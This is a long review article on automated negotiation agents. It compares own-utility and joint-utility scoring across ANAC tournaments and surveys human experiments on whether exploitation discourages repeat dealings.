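Waiting for Nice Tit for Tat to concede does not work, because it matches the other side's concessions. As Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2013) explain in *A Tit for Tat Negotiation Strategy for Real-Time Bilateral Negotiations*, the agent measures those concessions by how much they improve the offers it receives. It estimates the Nash point, the deal with the highest product of the two sides' utilities, and mirrors the other side's progress towards it. If the other side has come 70% of the way, Nice Tit for Tat makes an offer that is 30% away from the Nash point on its own side. If it just gave up the same amount in return, it would often settle for a utility of about one half, although many scenarios allow both sides to do much better. Among offers that are equally good for itself, it chooses the one it expects the other side to like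 most.

A team that holds out against Nice Tit for Tat therefore gets nothing extra, and a team that concedes gets a concession in return. Both unanimous teams had an average utility of 0.72 and a joint utility of 0.17. These figures happen to match the example in which every friend demands 0.50, though the paper does not list the actual deals.

Against the matcher, scores differed mainly by how the team made decisions. The voting teams had average utilities of 0.44 to 0.50 and joint utilities of 0.04 to 0.07. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues attribute this to the fact that voting doesn't guarantee unanimity. A deal that leaves one friend badly off can reduce both the team's average and the product. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the representative consulted nobody and still had an average utility of 0.70 and a joint utility of 0.15.

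Against competitors, the team is usually the side that does badly. Its three low utilities keep the product down, so a strategy that gets more for the team usually raises both scores. For example, conceding very slowly to Agent K increased the unanimous team's average utility from 0.29 to 0.65 and the joint utility from 0.03 to 0.15. No strategy helped much against IAMcrazyHaggler. All ten of the representative's sessions with it failed, and even the best team averaged only 0.19.

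The pattern also appears when we calculate what different deals would be worth, again assuming that ratings change in a straight line. When the friends give ground, they lose the least by conceding first on the payment date and then on the cancellation fee. In the deals below, they get everything they want on the other issues.

| What the hotel gets | Team average | Hotel's utility | Joint utility |
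|---|---|---|---|
| Its ideal payment date and cancellation fee | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Its ideal payment date, and 38% of the way to its ideal fee | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Its ideal payment date only | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| A quarter of the way to its ideal payment date | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Joint utility is highest when the team averages about 0.78. Below that level, a better deal for the team along this path also raises joint utility. Above it, the hotel's losses outweigh the team's gains. No team averaged more than 0.72 against the first four opponents, so the two scores were unlikely to disagree there. Only Agent Smith let teams average well above 0.78.

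The peak is so favorable to the friends because each friend's utility is a separate factor in the product. If the score were the team's average utility multiplied by the hotel's utility, the first deal in the table, which gives the hotel 0.75, would score highest. That score could conflict with the team's own interest at any average above 0.60, so the close agreement between the two published scores depends partly on how the study calculated joint utility.

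### How much did the hotel get?

The published results do not include the hotel's own utility, but the two scores allow an estimate. Since the friends supply three of the four factors in joint utility, dividing it by the cube of the team average would leave the hotel's utility if all three friends got exactly that average. For the two unanimous teams against Agent Smith, this gives:

Very slow: 0.04 / 0.97³ ≈ 0.04

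Faster: 0.16 / 0.68³ ≈ 0.51

These are rough estimates from rounded averages. In a single session, the method underestimates the hotel's utility when the friends' utilities differ, because unequal utilities have a smaller product than equal ones with the same average. In the earlier example, where the friends got 0.90, 0.75 and 0.50, the estimate for the hotel would be 0.46 instead of the actual 0.50.

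Differences between sessions can cause an error in the other direction. When the representative negotiated with IAMhaggler, the team's average utility was 0.26 and the joint utility was 0.05. The same calculation would give the hotel a utility of 2.8, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 1, so results must have varied widely across the ten sessions. If half of them had failed, for example, the successful ones would have averaged 0.52 for the team and 0.10 for joint utility, which would put the hotel near 0.71 in those sessions. Averaging the products can hide a high failure rate. The representative's team had the lowest average utility of all seven against IAMhaggler, but its joint utility was close to the best score of 0.06.

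The estimate for the very slow team against Agent Smith is safer because the hotel's utility can only fall in a narrow range. It can't be lower than the joint utility of 0.04, since no friend can get more than 1. With straight-line ratings, a team average of 0.97 means it can't be higher than about 0.06. For the faster team, the corresponding upper limit is 0.61, so the estimate of 0.51 is plausible, but it could be too high if the sessions varied a lot.

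The doctoral thesis *Complex Negotiations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sánchez Anguix, 2013) reports the team's joint utility and the opponent's utility separately for another set of team experiments. With results in that form, nobody would have to estimate the opponent's utility.

The estimates also make it possible to compare the product with a sum.

| Measure against Agent Smith | Unanimity, very slow | Unanimity, faster |
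|---|---|---|
| Team's average utility | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Hotel's utility (estimate) | 0.04 | 0.51 |
| Sum over four individuals | 2.95 | 2.55 |
| Sum over two sides | 1.01 | 1.19 |
| Joint utility, four factors | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Team average × hotel's utility | 0.04 | 0.35 |

If the team switches from faster to very slow concession, each friend gains 0.29 on average and the hotel loses about 0.47. Adding the utilities of all four individuals counts the team's gain three times, for a total of 0.87, so the exploiting strategy, very slow concession, has the higher total, whereas adding one utility per side counts the gain once and gives the faster strategy the higher total. Someone who reported total utility could therefore recommend either strategy, depending on whether they counted the team as three parties or one.

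Joint utility is higher with the faster strategy, whether the team's average utility is cubed or counted once in the product. When the team switches to very slow concession, the cube of its average almost triples, but the hotel's utility falls by more than 90%. Joint utility therefore drops to a quarter of its previous value if the average is cubed, and to about an eighth if it is counted once.

### The untested claim about relationships

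Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues call joint utility crucial for long-term relationships, but they assume, without testing it or citing evidence, that an exploited party may be reluctant to come back. Each team met Agent Smith ten times, but only to average out chance differences between sessions. Agent Smith could not refuse another negotiation, however badly the last one had gone. The joint utility of 0.16 suggests that the hotel got a better deal, but the experiment does not show whether a better deal would bring it back.

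Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues also give conflicting advice. In discussing their results, they suggest that a team that wants a long-term relationship should concede more to a conceder. But in their conclusion, they say that the two scores gave similar results, and they recommend waiting for conceders to give way and exploiting them.

The experiment is narrow even as a comparison of scores. The disagreement between the scores depends on one conceder, and another might have behaved differently near the deadline. The experiment used only one scenario with one set of weights, and the friends always wanted the same things to different degrees. Each pairing had only ten sessions, and the published tables give averages without any measure of spread. The opponents date from 2010 and 2011, so the results are weak evidence of how often current agents would let a team exploit them. Sanchez-Anguix and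 colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

### A broader follow-up

In *Can Social Agents Efficiently Perform in Automated Negotiation?*, Sanchez-Anguix, Tunalı and colleagues (2021) later tested a wider range of scenarios and opponents, though without teams. They built a "social agent" that tries to get a good deal for both sides. It explores for the first third of a session and accepts no offers during that time. It lowers its target only when the other side's offers improve, and by no more than 0.03 at a time. Once it has seen enough different offers to estimate the other side's preferences, it proposes the deal that has the highest product of utilities and still meets its target.

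The social agent and seven agents from the 2010 to 2012 competitions negotiated in six scenarios, with 120 sessions for each pairing. The social agent was designed to look after both sides, and it had the highest average utility for itself, 0.81, while the others had between 0.70 and 0.79. Its deals were also the closest to the Nash point, at an average distance of 0.08, compared with 0.12 to 0.27 for the others.

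Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues repeat the argument that exploited partners will stay away and add that agents may warn one another about selfish counterparts. Their tournament tested neither idea because it excluded agents that learn from one negotiation to the next, so a bad experience could not affect later sessions. They instead attribute the competitive agents' lower scores to failed negotiations. For example, The Negotiator Reloaded failed to reach a deal in 12.5% of its sessions, and in 26.67% of those against a copy of itself. The social agent reached a deal in every session.

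## Which strategies win or lose when the score changes?

In the hotel experiment, average utility and joint utility conflicted against only one opponent, an agent that conceded freely. Larger tournaments show the same conflict with other agents and scenarios. The conflict is easy to miss when many negotiations fail, because the agents that do worst for themselves then tend to do badly on joint scores too.

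### Holding out pays in single negotiations

Baarslag and colleagues compared the concession rates of the seven entrants in the 2010 competition with their final ranking, which counted only an agent's own utility. The top four (Agent K, Yushu, Nozomi and IAMhaggler) conceded at rates of 0.20 or less against the opponent that conceded steadily. They behaved differently against the hardliner, but all four let a conceding opponent keep conceding. Agent Smith, the only conceder among the entrants, finished last.

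Seven agents is a small sample, and toughness alone was not enough to do well. IAMcrazyHaggler had a concession rate of only 0.05 against both opponents but finished sixth. Baarslag and colleagues argue that matchers do less well because they don't exploit conceders, but the competition results cannot confirm this because no matcher entered.

*Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* provides more direct evidence. It used an optimisation program to search for the settings that gave an adjustable agent the highest utility across 1,120 training combinations of opponent and scenario. All six searches produced an extreme Boulware agent. When choosing its offers, the best one gave its own utility about 96% of the weight until the last second of a 60-second session. Against new opponents in new scenarios, its average utility was 0.795, compared with 0.563 for an older paper's settings,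 which conceded much earlier.

The researchers then entered the tuned agent in a tournament with 16 others. The table shows five of the 17, with their ranks in brackets. The last column is the product of the two average utilities.

| Agent | Own utility | Opponent's utility | Sum | Product of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned agent | 0.795 (1st) | 0.566 | 1.361 (9th) | 0.45 (9th) |
| RandomDance | 0.737 (5th) | 0.716 | 1.453 (1st) | 0.53 (1st) |
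| Boulware | 0.662 (9th) | 0.786 | 1.448 (2nd) | 0.52 (2nd) |
| Hardliner | 0.496 (16th) | 0.240 | 0.735 (17th) | 0.12 (17th) |
| Random counteroffers | 0.440 (17th) | 0.957 | 1.398 (5th) | 0.42 (11th) |

The tuned agent represented its owner best, but eight agents had a higher sum of both sides' utilities. One of them, which makes random counteroffers, gave its opponents nearly everything and earned less for its own side than any other agent, even the hardliner that failed to reach a deal in half its sessions. A high sum therefore doesn't show that an agent represents its owner well. The random agent does less well when the score is the product of the two utilities.

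Different strategies can also have nearly the same sum. Rubio Bizcaino (2022), in *Investigation of the fairness metrics in automated negotiations*, tested seven strategies in a single scenario. Their average sums all fell between 1.060 and 1.091, but their average distances from the Nash point ranged from 0.129 to 0.257. The tit-for-tat agent came closest to the Nash point but had the second-lowest sum, above only the hardliner's. The sum barely changes when one side gains about as much as the other loses.

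### Who won the competition's prizes?

From 2010 to 2013, ANAC ranked agents only by their own utility, and Agent K, HardHeaded, CUHKAgent and Fawkes won in turn. The competition added a joint score in 2014, according to *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation*. After the first six years, the organisers concluded that "it does not pay to be too nice", because uncooperative agents exploit nice ones (Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2015, *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, 2010–2015*). They limit this conclusion to negotiations between software agents, where human emotions play no role.

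*The Sixth Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC 2015)* (Fujita, Aydoğan and colleagues, 2017) describes a contest in which three parties negotiated at a time and all three had to agree. It had two finals, one scored on an agent's own utility and the other on the product of the three parties' utilities. The organisers divided 24 entrants into four pools, and the best two in each pool on each score advanced to the final for that score. Atlas3 won both finals, with an average utility of 0.481 in the first and an average product of 0.324 in the second.

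The results differed much more below first place. Only three of the eight finalists on own utility also reached the final for the product. The runners-up, ParsAgent on own utility and Mercury on the product, each failed to qualify for the other final. RandomDance came third on own utility and sixth on the product, but it faced different opponents in the two finals.

The organisers called their joint score the Nash product, but they did not subtract the reservation values. In two of the ten scenarios, each of the three parties had a reservation value of 0.7. If one of them had ended the talks before any discount for delay applied, the product would have been 0.7³, or 0.343. That is higher than Atlas3's winning average, so a breakdown could score as well as a good deal.

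The 2017 competition again had one prize for own utility and one for the product. ANAC's *Eighth International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition* (2017) lists PonPokoAgent as the winner on own utility. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) names AgreeableAgent2018 as the 2018 winner, while an early version of HerbT+ won that year's category for the good of the whole group.

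The competition's main contest went back to two-party negotiations in 2019, and the 2022 edition used the sum of the two agents' utilities as its joint score. *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025) reports that DreamTeam109Agent narrowly won both prizes that year. It scored 0.7247 against 0.7238 on own utility, and 1.4605 against 1.4564 on the sum.

### Three scores, three winners

Renting later reran the 2022 tournament with five times as many sessions, after one team had fixed the bugs in its agent. This time each score had a different winner. The table shows five of the 19 agents.

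| Agent | Own utility | Opponent's utility | Average product | Sum | Sessions with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | **0.739** | 0.696 | 0.570 | 1.435 | 89.1% |
| RGAgent | 0.707 | 0.750 | **0.593** | 1.457 | 88.6% |
| Agent007 | 0.660 | 0.851 | 0.549 | **1.511** | 99.0% |
| AgentFish | 0.590 | 0.911 | 0.530 | 1.501 | 99.7% |
| SmartAgent | 0.551 | 0.362 | 0.344 | 0.913 | 57.4% |

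ChargingBoul scored highest for its own side but came second on the product and sixth on the sum. SmartAgent came last on all three scores because so many of its sessions ended without a deal, which gave both sides 0. Across the tournament, 18.4% of sessions ended this way.

Agent007 ranks above RGAgent by the sum of utilities but below it by the product. Agent007 made 12% more deals, but RGAgent's deals were better. Dividing each score by the share of sessions with a deal shows that RGAgent's deals were 8% better by the sum and 21% better by the product. The 8% advantage is too small to offset Agent007's extra deals, while the 21% advantage is large enough. An agent can therefore win on joint utility even if it fails to reach a deal in more than a tenth of its negotiations.

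The 2022 agents could also remember earlier sessions. ANAC had allowed this in 2013, but without telling agents who their opponents were. It allowed it again in 2017 and 2018, when the same agents repeated the same negotiation several times. The 2021 edition also allowed it and revealed the opponents' names, but only two of eight entrants learned from past sessions. In 2022, each pair met 50 times in a row, always in a new scenario, and 11 of the 19 agents used their records of earlier sessions.

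DreamTeam109Agent kept a list of acceptable outcomes for each opponent and lengthened it if earlier sessions had gone badly. Tjaronchery10Agent refused to concede in its first few sessions with an opponent, and began to concede only if refusing had not worked after three sessions. When Renting erased all records after every session, DreamTeam109Agent fell from third to 17th on own utility, and SmartAgent rose from last to eighth.

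Even these editions did not test whether an exploited party would come back, because the schedule forced every pair to keep negotiating. An agent could only change how it treated an opponent it had met before.

### Weighting one's own side against the total

An owner may care about the other parties without wanting an agent that gives everything away. HerbT+, the agent in *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation*, lets the owner set the balance with a number β between 0 and 1:

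goal = (1 − β) × own utility + β × (sum of all utilities / number of parties)

If β is 0, only the owner's utility counts, and if β is 1, everyone's counts equally. With three parties and β at 0.5, the owner's utility has a weight of two thirds, four times the one sixth given to each of the others.

HerbT+ has no access to its opponents' utility functions, so it uses machine learning to estimate how likely each opponent is to accept an offer, and treats that probability as a measure of how much the opponent values the offer. It maximises its own utility and total utility separately, then combines the two using the owner's weights.

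HerbT+'s designers compared it with the top 15 agents from the 2015 to 2018 competitions, in negotiations that involved 63 agents in total. When total utility had a substantial weight in the goal, HerbT+ beat all the others, with a few minor exceptions. This is little evidence of how well it would serve owners who care almost entirely about their own utility.

The social part of the goal is a sum, so it does not protect whoever gets least. In the earlier three-deal example, the formula with β at 1 would rank deal P above the even deal Q, even if the agent's own side were the one that got 0.30.

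### When the scores agree and when they part

An agent's strategy affects both whether the parties reach a deal and how they divide the value. Turning an impasse into a deal usually raises every score. Taking a larger share of a deal that would have happened anyway raises the agent's own utility, but beyond some point it lowers the product of the parties' utilities.

Renting's results for individual pairings make it possible to separate these effects. AgentFish concedes freely, and SmartAgent often holds out until the session fails. The table shows how four agents did against each of them, including AgentFish against a copy of itself. Each cell lists the agent's utility, its opponent's utility, and their sum.

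| Agent | Against AgentFish | Against SmartAgent |
|---|---|---|
| ProcrastinAgent | 1.00 / 0.39 / 1.39 | 0.27 / 0.28 / 0.55 |
| RGAgent | 0.93 / 0.64 / 1.57 | 0.47 / 0.61 / 1.08 |
| MiCRO | 0.88 / 0.72 / 1.59 | 0.21 / 0.18 / 0.39 |
| AgentFish | 0.77 / 0.77 / 1.54 | 0.44 / 0.99 / 1.43 |

Against AgentFish, ProcrastinAgent had the highest own utility of all 19 agents, but it ranked last whether we add or multiply the two agents' average utilities. The hotel experiment showed the same reversal, but this result comes from a different conceder, randomly generated scenarios and thousands of sessions.

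Against SmartAgent, MiCRO had both the lowest utility of its own and the lowest sum, because neither side got anything when they failed to agree. AgentFish got more than twice as much utility for itself by giving in, and it also had the highest sum, but nearly all the extra value went to SmartAgent. A high sum against a tough opponent can therefore mean that the opponent has exploited the agent.

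An agent's ranking also depends on the scenario. Renting divided the scenarios into three groups by how strongly the parties' interests conflicted. The agents reached a deal in 93% of sessions where the conflict was weakest and 68% where it was strongest. DreamTeam109Agent, which tries hard to avoid ending without a deal, ranked seventh on own utility in the group with the weakest conflict and first in the group with the strongest. When failing to agree is the main risk, willingness to settle raises an agent's own utility as well as the two sides' total.

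An older experiment found a similar pattern among agents that learned to negotiate. Sunder, Vig and colleagues (2018), in *Prosocial or Selfish?*, trained small neural networks to negotiate over which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause was worth a positive or negative number of points to each side, and the researchers reported scores as a fraction of the most a party could earn. Selfish agents received their own points as a reward. Prosocial agents received theirs only if the deal was Pareto-optimal and left both sides with a positive score, and they received a penalty for any other deal. Both kinds received a penalty if there was no deal.

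| Pairing | Sessions with a deal | Scores | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prosocial agents, trained together | 96% | 0.65 and 0.66 | 1.31 |
| Two selfish agents, trained together | 88% | 0.54 and 0.69 | 1.23 |
| Selfish and prosocial, trained separately | 90% | 0.75 and 0.44 | 1.19 |
| Two selfish agents, trained separately | 59% | 0.42 and 0.48 | 0.90 |

The selfish agent in the third row scored 0.75 against a prosocial opponent but 0.48 against an unfamiliar selfish one. The selfish opponent scored 0.42, slightly less than the prosocial opponent's 0.44. Being selfish therefore helped against an agent that gave way, but not against one that refused to. Two selfish agents that had trained together did better because one of them had learned to compromise.

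Sunder and colleagues also had 38 people negotiate with the agents. The choice of reward made little difference to the agents' own scores, which were 0.58 and 0.61 for the two selfish agents and 0.58 and 0.57 for the two prosocial ones. People scored much higher with the prosocial agents (0.62 and 0.57) than with the selfish ones (0.44 and 0.39). The researchers rewarded people for outscoring the agent, which may have made them less willing to accept a poor deal.

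### How the pool of opponents affects the ranking

An average over a tournament treats every opponent as equally likely, so it depends on who enters. Renting recalculated the 2022 results for all 524,268 possible groups of two or more agents. Every agent, even SmartAgent, had the highest own utility in some groups. ChargingBoul came first on own utility in about 68% of the groups it belonged to, and Agent007 came first on the sum of both sides' utilities in about 70% of its groups. Renting explains that a tough agent wins among conceders because it can exploit them all, while a conceding agent can win among tough ones because they fail to agree with each other.

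The clearest example is MiCRO, a strategy de Jonge designed as a simple benchmark. It ranks all possible deals by its own utility and proposes the best one first. Each time the opponent makes a new offer, MiCRO proposes the next deal on its list. If the opponent repeats an earlier offer, MiCRO repeats one of its own. It accepts any offer at least as good for itself as the worst deal it is currently willing to propose. It needs no information about the opponent's preferences.

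In Renting's rerun, MiCRO came only 10th on own utility and 15th on the sum, because many of its sessions with stubborn agents failed. But two copies of MiCRO earned 0.82 each, for a sum of 1.64, the best result of any agent playing itself. Neither owner could do better by switching agents while the other kept MiCRO, which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. SuperAgent was the only other agent in the tournament that formed one with its own copy, at 0.77 each. ChargingBoul did not, because MiCRO earned slightly more against it than a second ChargingBoul would have.

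Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues extended MiCRO to negotiations among three parties. Their version makes a new concession only if each opponent has made at least as many concessions as it has. Otherwise two MiCRO agents could keep conceding to each other while a third party held out and benefited from both agents' concessions. Accepting a new offer also counts as a concession, because the talks could otherwise get stuck.

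The researchers tested it in ten scenarios from 2015 against three former winners, using every possible combination of agents.

| Agent | Average utility | Utility when there was a deal | Sessions with a deal | Average utility among three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.814 | 0.875 | 92.6% | 0.837 |
| AgreeableAgent2018 | 0.805 | 0.817 | 98.3% | 0.815 |
| PonPoko | 0.796 | 0.881 | 89.6% | 0.746 |
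| Atlas3 | 0.758 | 0.765 | 99.0% | 0.851 |

MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent2018 is small enough to be due to chance. Atlas3, which had won both finals in 2015, came last in this pool, but three copies of it reached a combined utility of 2.55, higher than three copies of any other agent. Three copies of MiCRO reached 2.51.

However, a group of Atlas3 agents is easy to exploit. If one owner switches to AgreeableAgent2018, that owner's utility rises from 0.85 to 0.99, while the other two owners' utilities fall to 0.70 each. The combined utility drops to 2.39, and the product of the three averages from 0.62 to 0.49. In a group of three MiCROs, an owner who switches to another agent gets at most 0.76 instead of 0.84.

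## Does being exploited make people unwilling to deal again?

Unlike software agents in a tournament, people can refuse to deal again with someone who has exploited them. They can also come back and bargain harder, carry out the deal poorly, or warn others. Experiments with people have covered each of these reactions, but few staged real exploitation. Most varied something related, such as how much there was to divide, how angry one side seemed, or whether the parties haggled.

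### Measuring how people feel about a deal

Negotiation psychologists use the term subjective value for how a party feels, after a negotiation, about the deal, the process, itself and the relationship. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, developed a questionnaire to measure it. They asked 103 students, members of the public and professional negotiators what had mattered to them in past negotiations, and had negotiation scholars sort the answers. The answers fell into four groups, and the final questionnaire has four questions on each group, all answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

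Curhan and colleagues then tried the questionnaire on 104 business students, who negotiated in random pairs over the transfer of recycling equipment. The table shows how each part of the questionnaire correlated with the points a student won and with how much the student wanted to negotiate with the same person again. A correlation of 0 means two things are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together.

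| Feelings about | Example of a question | Correlation with own points | Correlation with wish to negotiate again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Are you satisfied with what the terms give you? | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Oneself | Did you lose face? | −0.06 | 0.31 |
| The process | Did the other side listen to your concerns? | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| The relationship | Do you trust the other side more now? | 0.05 | 0.71 |

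Students who won few points were only slightly less satisfied with the outcome, and they felt about as good about the relationship as everyone else. Their wish to negotiate again depended much more on the process and the relationship than on the points. But part of that link comes from the wording, because one of the relationship questions asks whether the negotiation laid a good foundation for the future.

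### Who wants to face the same person again?

A better test came near the end of the course. The students rated three past negotiating counterparts as possible teammates for a final exercise, in which teams would negotiate against each other. The exercise counted towards their grades, and the instructor used the ratings to form the teams, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

Subjective value predicted these ratings, but points did not. A student whose subjective value was one standard deviation higher gave a rating 0.42 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.05 for the student's own points. Personality does not seem to explain the result, since subjective value did not correlate significantly with agreeableness or any other trait in the study. But the ratings may hide some reluctance to negotiate against the same person again, because someone who bargains hard is unpleasant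 to face but useful as a teammate.

Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, asked people directly about their counterparts in a study with two rounds of negotiation. People who felt better after the first round were more eager to negotiate with the same counterpart again, but their economic results in that round did not predict how eager they were.

In the first of three studies in *The Influence of Past Negotiations on Negotiation Counterpart Preferences* (Reb, 2008), 76 undergraduates negotiated an eight-issue job contract in pairs, as recruiter and candidate. The more points they won, the more they wanted to negotiate with the same person again, with a correlation of 0.32. Reb concludes that this happens because people like a counterpart who has given them a good deal, but the figures only partly support that explanation. Points had a correlation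 of 0.26 with liking, and liking had an effect of 0.46 on the wish to negotiate again, so liking accounts for 0.26 × 0.46, or 0.12, of the 0.32. The remaining 0.20 is larger, although it fell just short of statistical significance.

The students in Reb's study worked out their scores together with their counterparts before answering the questions. That may have made a poor result harder to overlook than it was for the business students.

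Correlations like these cannot show that a bad deal causes reluctance, because an unpleasant counterpart could cause both. Reb's other two studies avoid this problem by assigning the quality of the deal at random. Students negotiated the price of coffee for a hotel, and the buyer could pay up to $3.75 a pound. The seller's minimum was $3.15 in the easy version, which left 60 cents to divide, and $3.65 in the hard version, which left 10 cents. Each cent was worth a hypothetical bonus of $50, so an even split gave each side $1,500 in the easy version and $250 in the hard one. The table shows how much the students wanted to negotiate with the same person again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

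| Group and time of rating | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| 36 students, after the negotiation | 5.94 | 4.95 |
| 148 other students, after the negotiation | 5.38 | 4.82 |
| Those who then read how much there had been to divide | 5.63 | 5.50 |
| Those who then read something irrelevant | 5.34 | 4.90 |

The gap is about 0.8 standard deviations in the first row and about 0.4 in the larger group. A poor result therefore makes people less willing to deal again, even without exploitation. The students blamed their counterparts for a difficult situation, and the effect disappeared once they learned how little there had been to share.

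If people react to the size of their own gain rather than to their share, the usual argument about exploitation is weaker. A seller who got only a tenth of the value in the easy version would earn $300, more than a seller who got half the value in the hard version. Reb did not report whether sellers in that position were content. The average ratings stayed above the middle of the scale in every group, so even the disappointed students were, on average, willing to negotiate again.

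Familiarity can keep people in unprofitable relationships. Reb describes experiments by Tenbrunsel and colleagues (1999) in which people could talk to several possible partners before making a deal with one. They tended to choose someone they already knew, and those deals were on average worse than deals between strangers.

In *Infuriating Impasses*, Yip and Schweinsberg (2017) found in three studies that people were more likely to walk away from a negotiation when their counterpart expressed anger, partly because they took the anger as a sign of selfishness. These people were leaving a negotiation in progress, though, so an aggressive negotiator loses the current deal as well as any later ones.

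More recent work also links people's feelings about a counterpart with their willingness to negotiate with them again. The Program on Negotiation's *Relationship Building in Negotiation* summarises five studies by Townsend, Kray and Delecourt (2026), with over 2,000 participants. Business students rated female counterparts higher than male ones on trust, fairness and listening, and were also keener to negotiate with women again.

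Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people say they would do. Hart and Schweitzer (2020) point out in *Getting to less* that negotiation experiments usually end by asking participants whether they would like to meet again, without having them do so.

### Ending a relationship when money is at stake

In an economics experiment, *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004), employers hired workers for one period at a time over 15 periods, so people could leave a trading partner after any period. An employer offered a payment and named the effort it wanted, from 1 to 10. In the main version, the worker could accept the payment and then choose any effort level.

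Each unit of effort earned the employer 10 points, and full effort cost the worker 18 points. A trade with full effort therefore created 82 points. If the employer paid 59, each side ended up with 41.

| Worker's choice after accepting 59 points | Employer's result | Worker's result |
|---|---|---|
| Full effort (10) | 100 − 59 = 41 | 59 − 18 = 41 |
| Minimum effort (1) | 10 − 59 = −49 | 59 − 0 = 59 |

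The worker could gain 18 points by doing the minimum, and the employer would lose 90. The employer's only remedy was to hire someone else next time. Everyone had a fixed identification number, so employers could make private offers to workers who had treated them well and ignore those who had not.

This remedy would not work if everyone were selfish and knew that everyone else was too. A worker would do the minimum in the last period whatever had happened before, so employers would pay little in that period. The worker would then have nothing to lose by doing the minimum in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. In practice, employers ended relationships with workers who gave low effort, and Brown and colleagues found that this had a powerful effect. In the relationships that lasted, employers shared the gains generously and workers gave high effort from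 the beginning.

Long-term relationships disappeared when the experimenters enforced the contracts, so that workers had to give the effort they had agreed to. Brown and colleagues report that most trades were then one-off deals that began with a public offer, and that the traders did not care whom they dealt with. Without enforcement, people had stayed with good partners and left bad ones because a bad partner could still hurt them after they had agreed on terms.

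This limits what we can conclude from the experiment about joint utility. In simulated tournaments, the agents' utilities depend only on the agreed terms, as if someone always enforced the contract. The market with enforced contracts is the closer match, and it gave people little reason to remember how a partner had treated them. The exploitation also took a different form, because a worker who does the minimum breaks a promise, whereas a tough negotiator gets the other side to agree to poor terms.

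In the original market there were more workers than jobs, so a worker who lost an employer risked earning only 5 points in the next period. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004) reversed this in *Competition and Relational Contracts*, where ten employers competed for seven workers. A worker could now cheat one employer and move to another who didn't know about it. Leaving a worker was also harder for an employer, since at least three of the ten had to go without one in every period. An employer without a worker earned 0, which was still better than losing 49 points to a worker who did the minimum.

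The study involved 255 students in Zurich, split between this market and two comparison versions. The market as a whole performed as well as the original one. Brown and colleagues had predicted that employers could keep good workers by paying them more than a new employer would. Even a worker with another job to go to would then lose something by cheating.

Evidence from real businesses is less encouraging. Brown and colleagues cite McMillan and Woodruff (1999), who found that Vietnamese firms gave less informal credit to customers who could easily buy elsewhere. Managers apparently expected the threat of ending the relationship to matter less to these customers. Students in a laboratory may also find it easier to leave a partner than a firm would, because they have no equipment, staff or stock tied to that partner.

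### Bargaining harder the next time

People who deal again may behave differently. In *Accounting for reciprocity in negotiation and social exchange*, Mislin, Boumgarden and colleagues (2015) studied how an earlier exchange carries over into a complex negotiation with several issues. Whether the earlier exchange had been profitable affected how people felt about their counterpart, how much they cared about the counterpart's results, and the positions they opened with. Mislin and colleagues describe this as settling scores, which can mean returning a favour as well as taking revenge.

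In the two-round study by Curhan and colleagues, people with higher subjective value after the first round got better results for themselves in the second, and the two sides' combined results were better too. This held after the researchers accounted for how well people had done economically in the first round. The finding suggests that an agent that will meet the same person again could benefit from accepting a slightly worse deal to leave that person in a good mood.

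However, the researchers measured the feelings rather than assigning them at random. A skilled or good-humoured negotiator may enjoy the first round and also do well in the second, even if the enjoyment didn't cause the later success. A randomized experiment would have to make some people feel good about a deal without changing its terms.

Good feelings can also do harm when the next negotiation is with someone else. MIT Sloan describes two experiments by Curhan and William Becker on people who negotiate with one partner after another, as purchasing managers and sales representatives do. According to MIT News, feeling successful after one negotiation sometimes damaged later ones. Any benefit of leaving a counterpart satisfied may therefore be limited to dealings with that counterpart.

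Other experiments have varied the winner's tactics, which gives better evidence of cause and effect. Hart and Schweitzer review several in which one side expressed anger. People who faced anger trusted the other side less afterwards, contributed less in a later game, and more often abandoned a deal they had accepted when a competing offer came along. Exploding offers, which expire unless the other side accepts them quickly, also reduced later contributions. These studies show that aggressive behavior can damage later cooperation, but not that poor terms obtained politely would have the same effect.

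The two are hard to separate because the demands themselves can feel aggressive. Lipp reports an online experiment in which 212 people negotiated only by exchanging offers. A more aggressive counteroffer lowered subjective value for both negotiators.

### Doing less after the deal

Hart and Schweitzer's own experiments measured the work people did after agreeing on a wage. Participants believed their employer was another participant, but the employer actually worked for the researchers. Some participants negotiated their wage with an employer who, in most of the experiments, opened at 150 points out of a budget of 500 and went no higher than 250. Others were told that the wage was 250 and not negotiable.

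Everyone then did a dull or creative task that earned money for the employer, such as counting the letter "e" in strings of random letters, writing short essays or moving sliders on a screen. The participants' pay was already fixed, so any effort was a kind of gift to the employer.

| Sample | Measure of work | Negotiated wage | Fixed wage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 211, laboratory | Strings counted correctly | 24.7 | 34.2 | −28% |
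| 162, laboratory | Words written | 96.4 | 132.6 | −27% |
| 259, online | Sliders placed correctly | 37.9 | 44.0 | −14% |
| 190, laboratory | Strings counted correctly | 21.5 | 26.4 | −19% |
| 188, laboratory | Strings counted correctly | 23.9 | 29.6 | −19% |
| 232, online | Items moved | 31.0 | 40.7 | −24% |

People who had negotiated did less work in all six experiments. The differences were fairly small, about 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, because people varied a great deal in how hard they worked. In both online experiments, the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, such as the wage people had expected.

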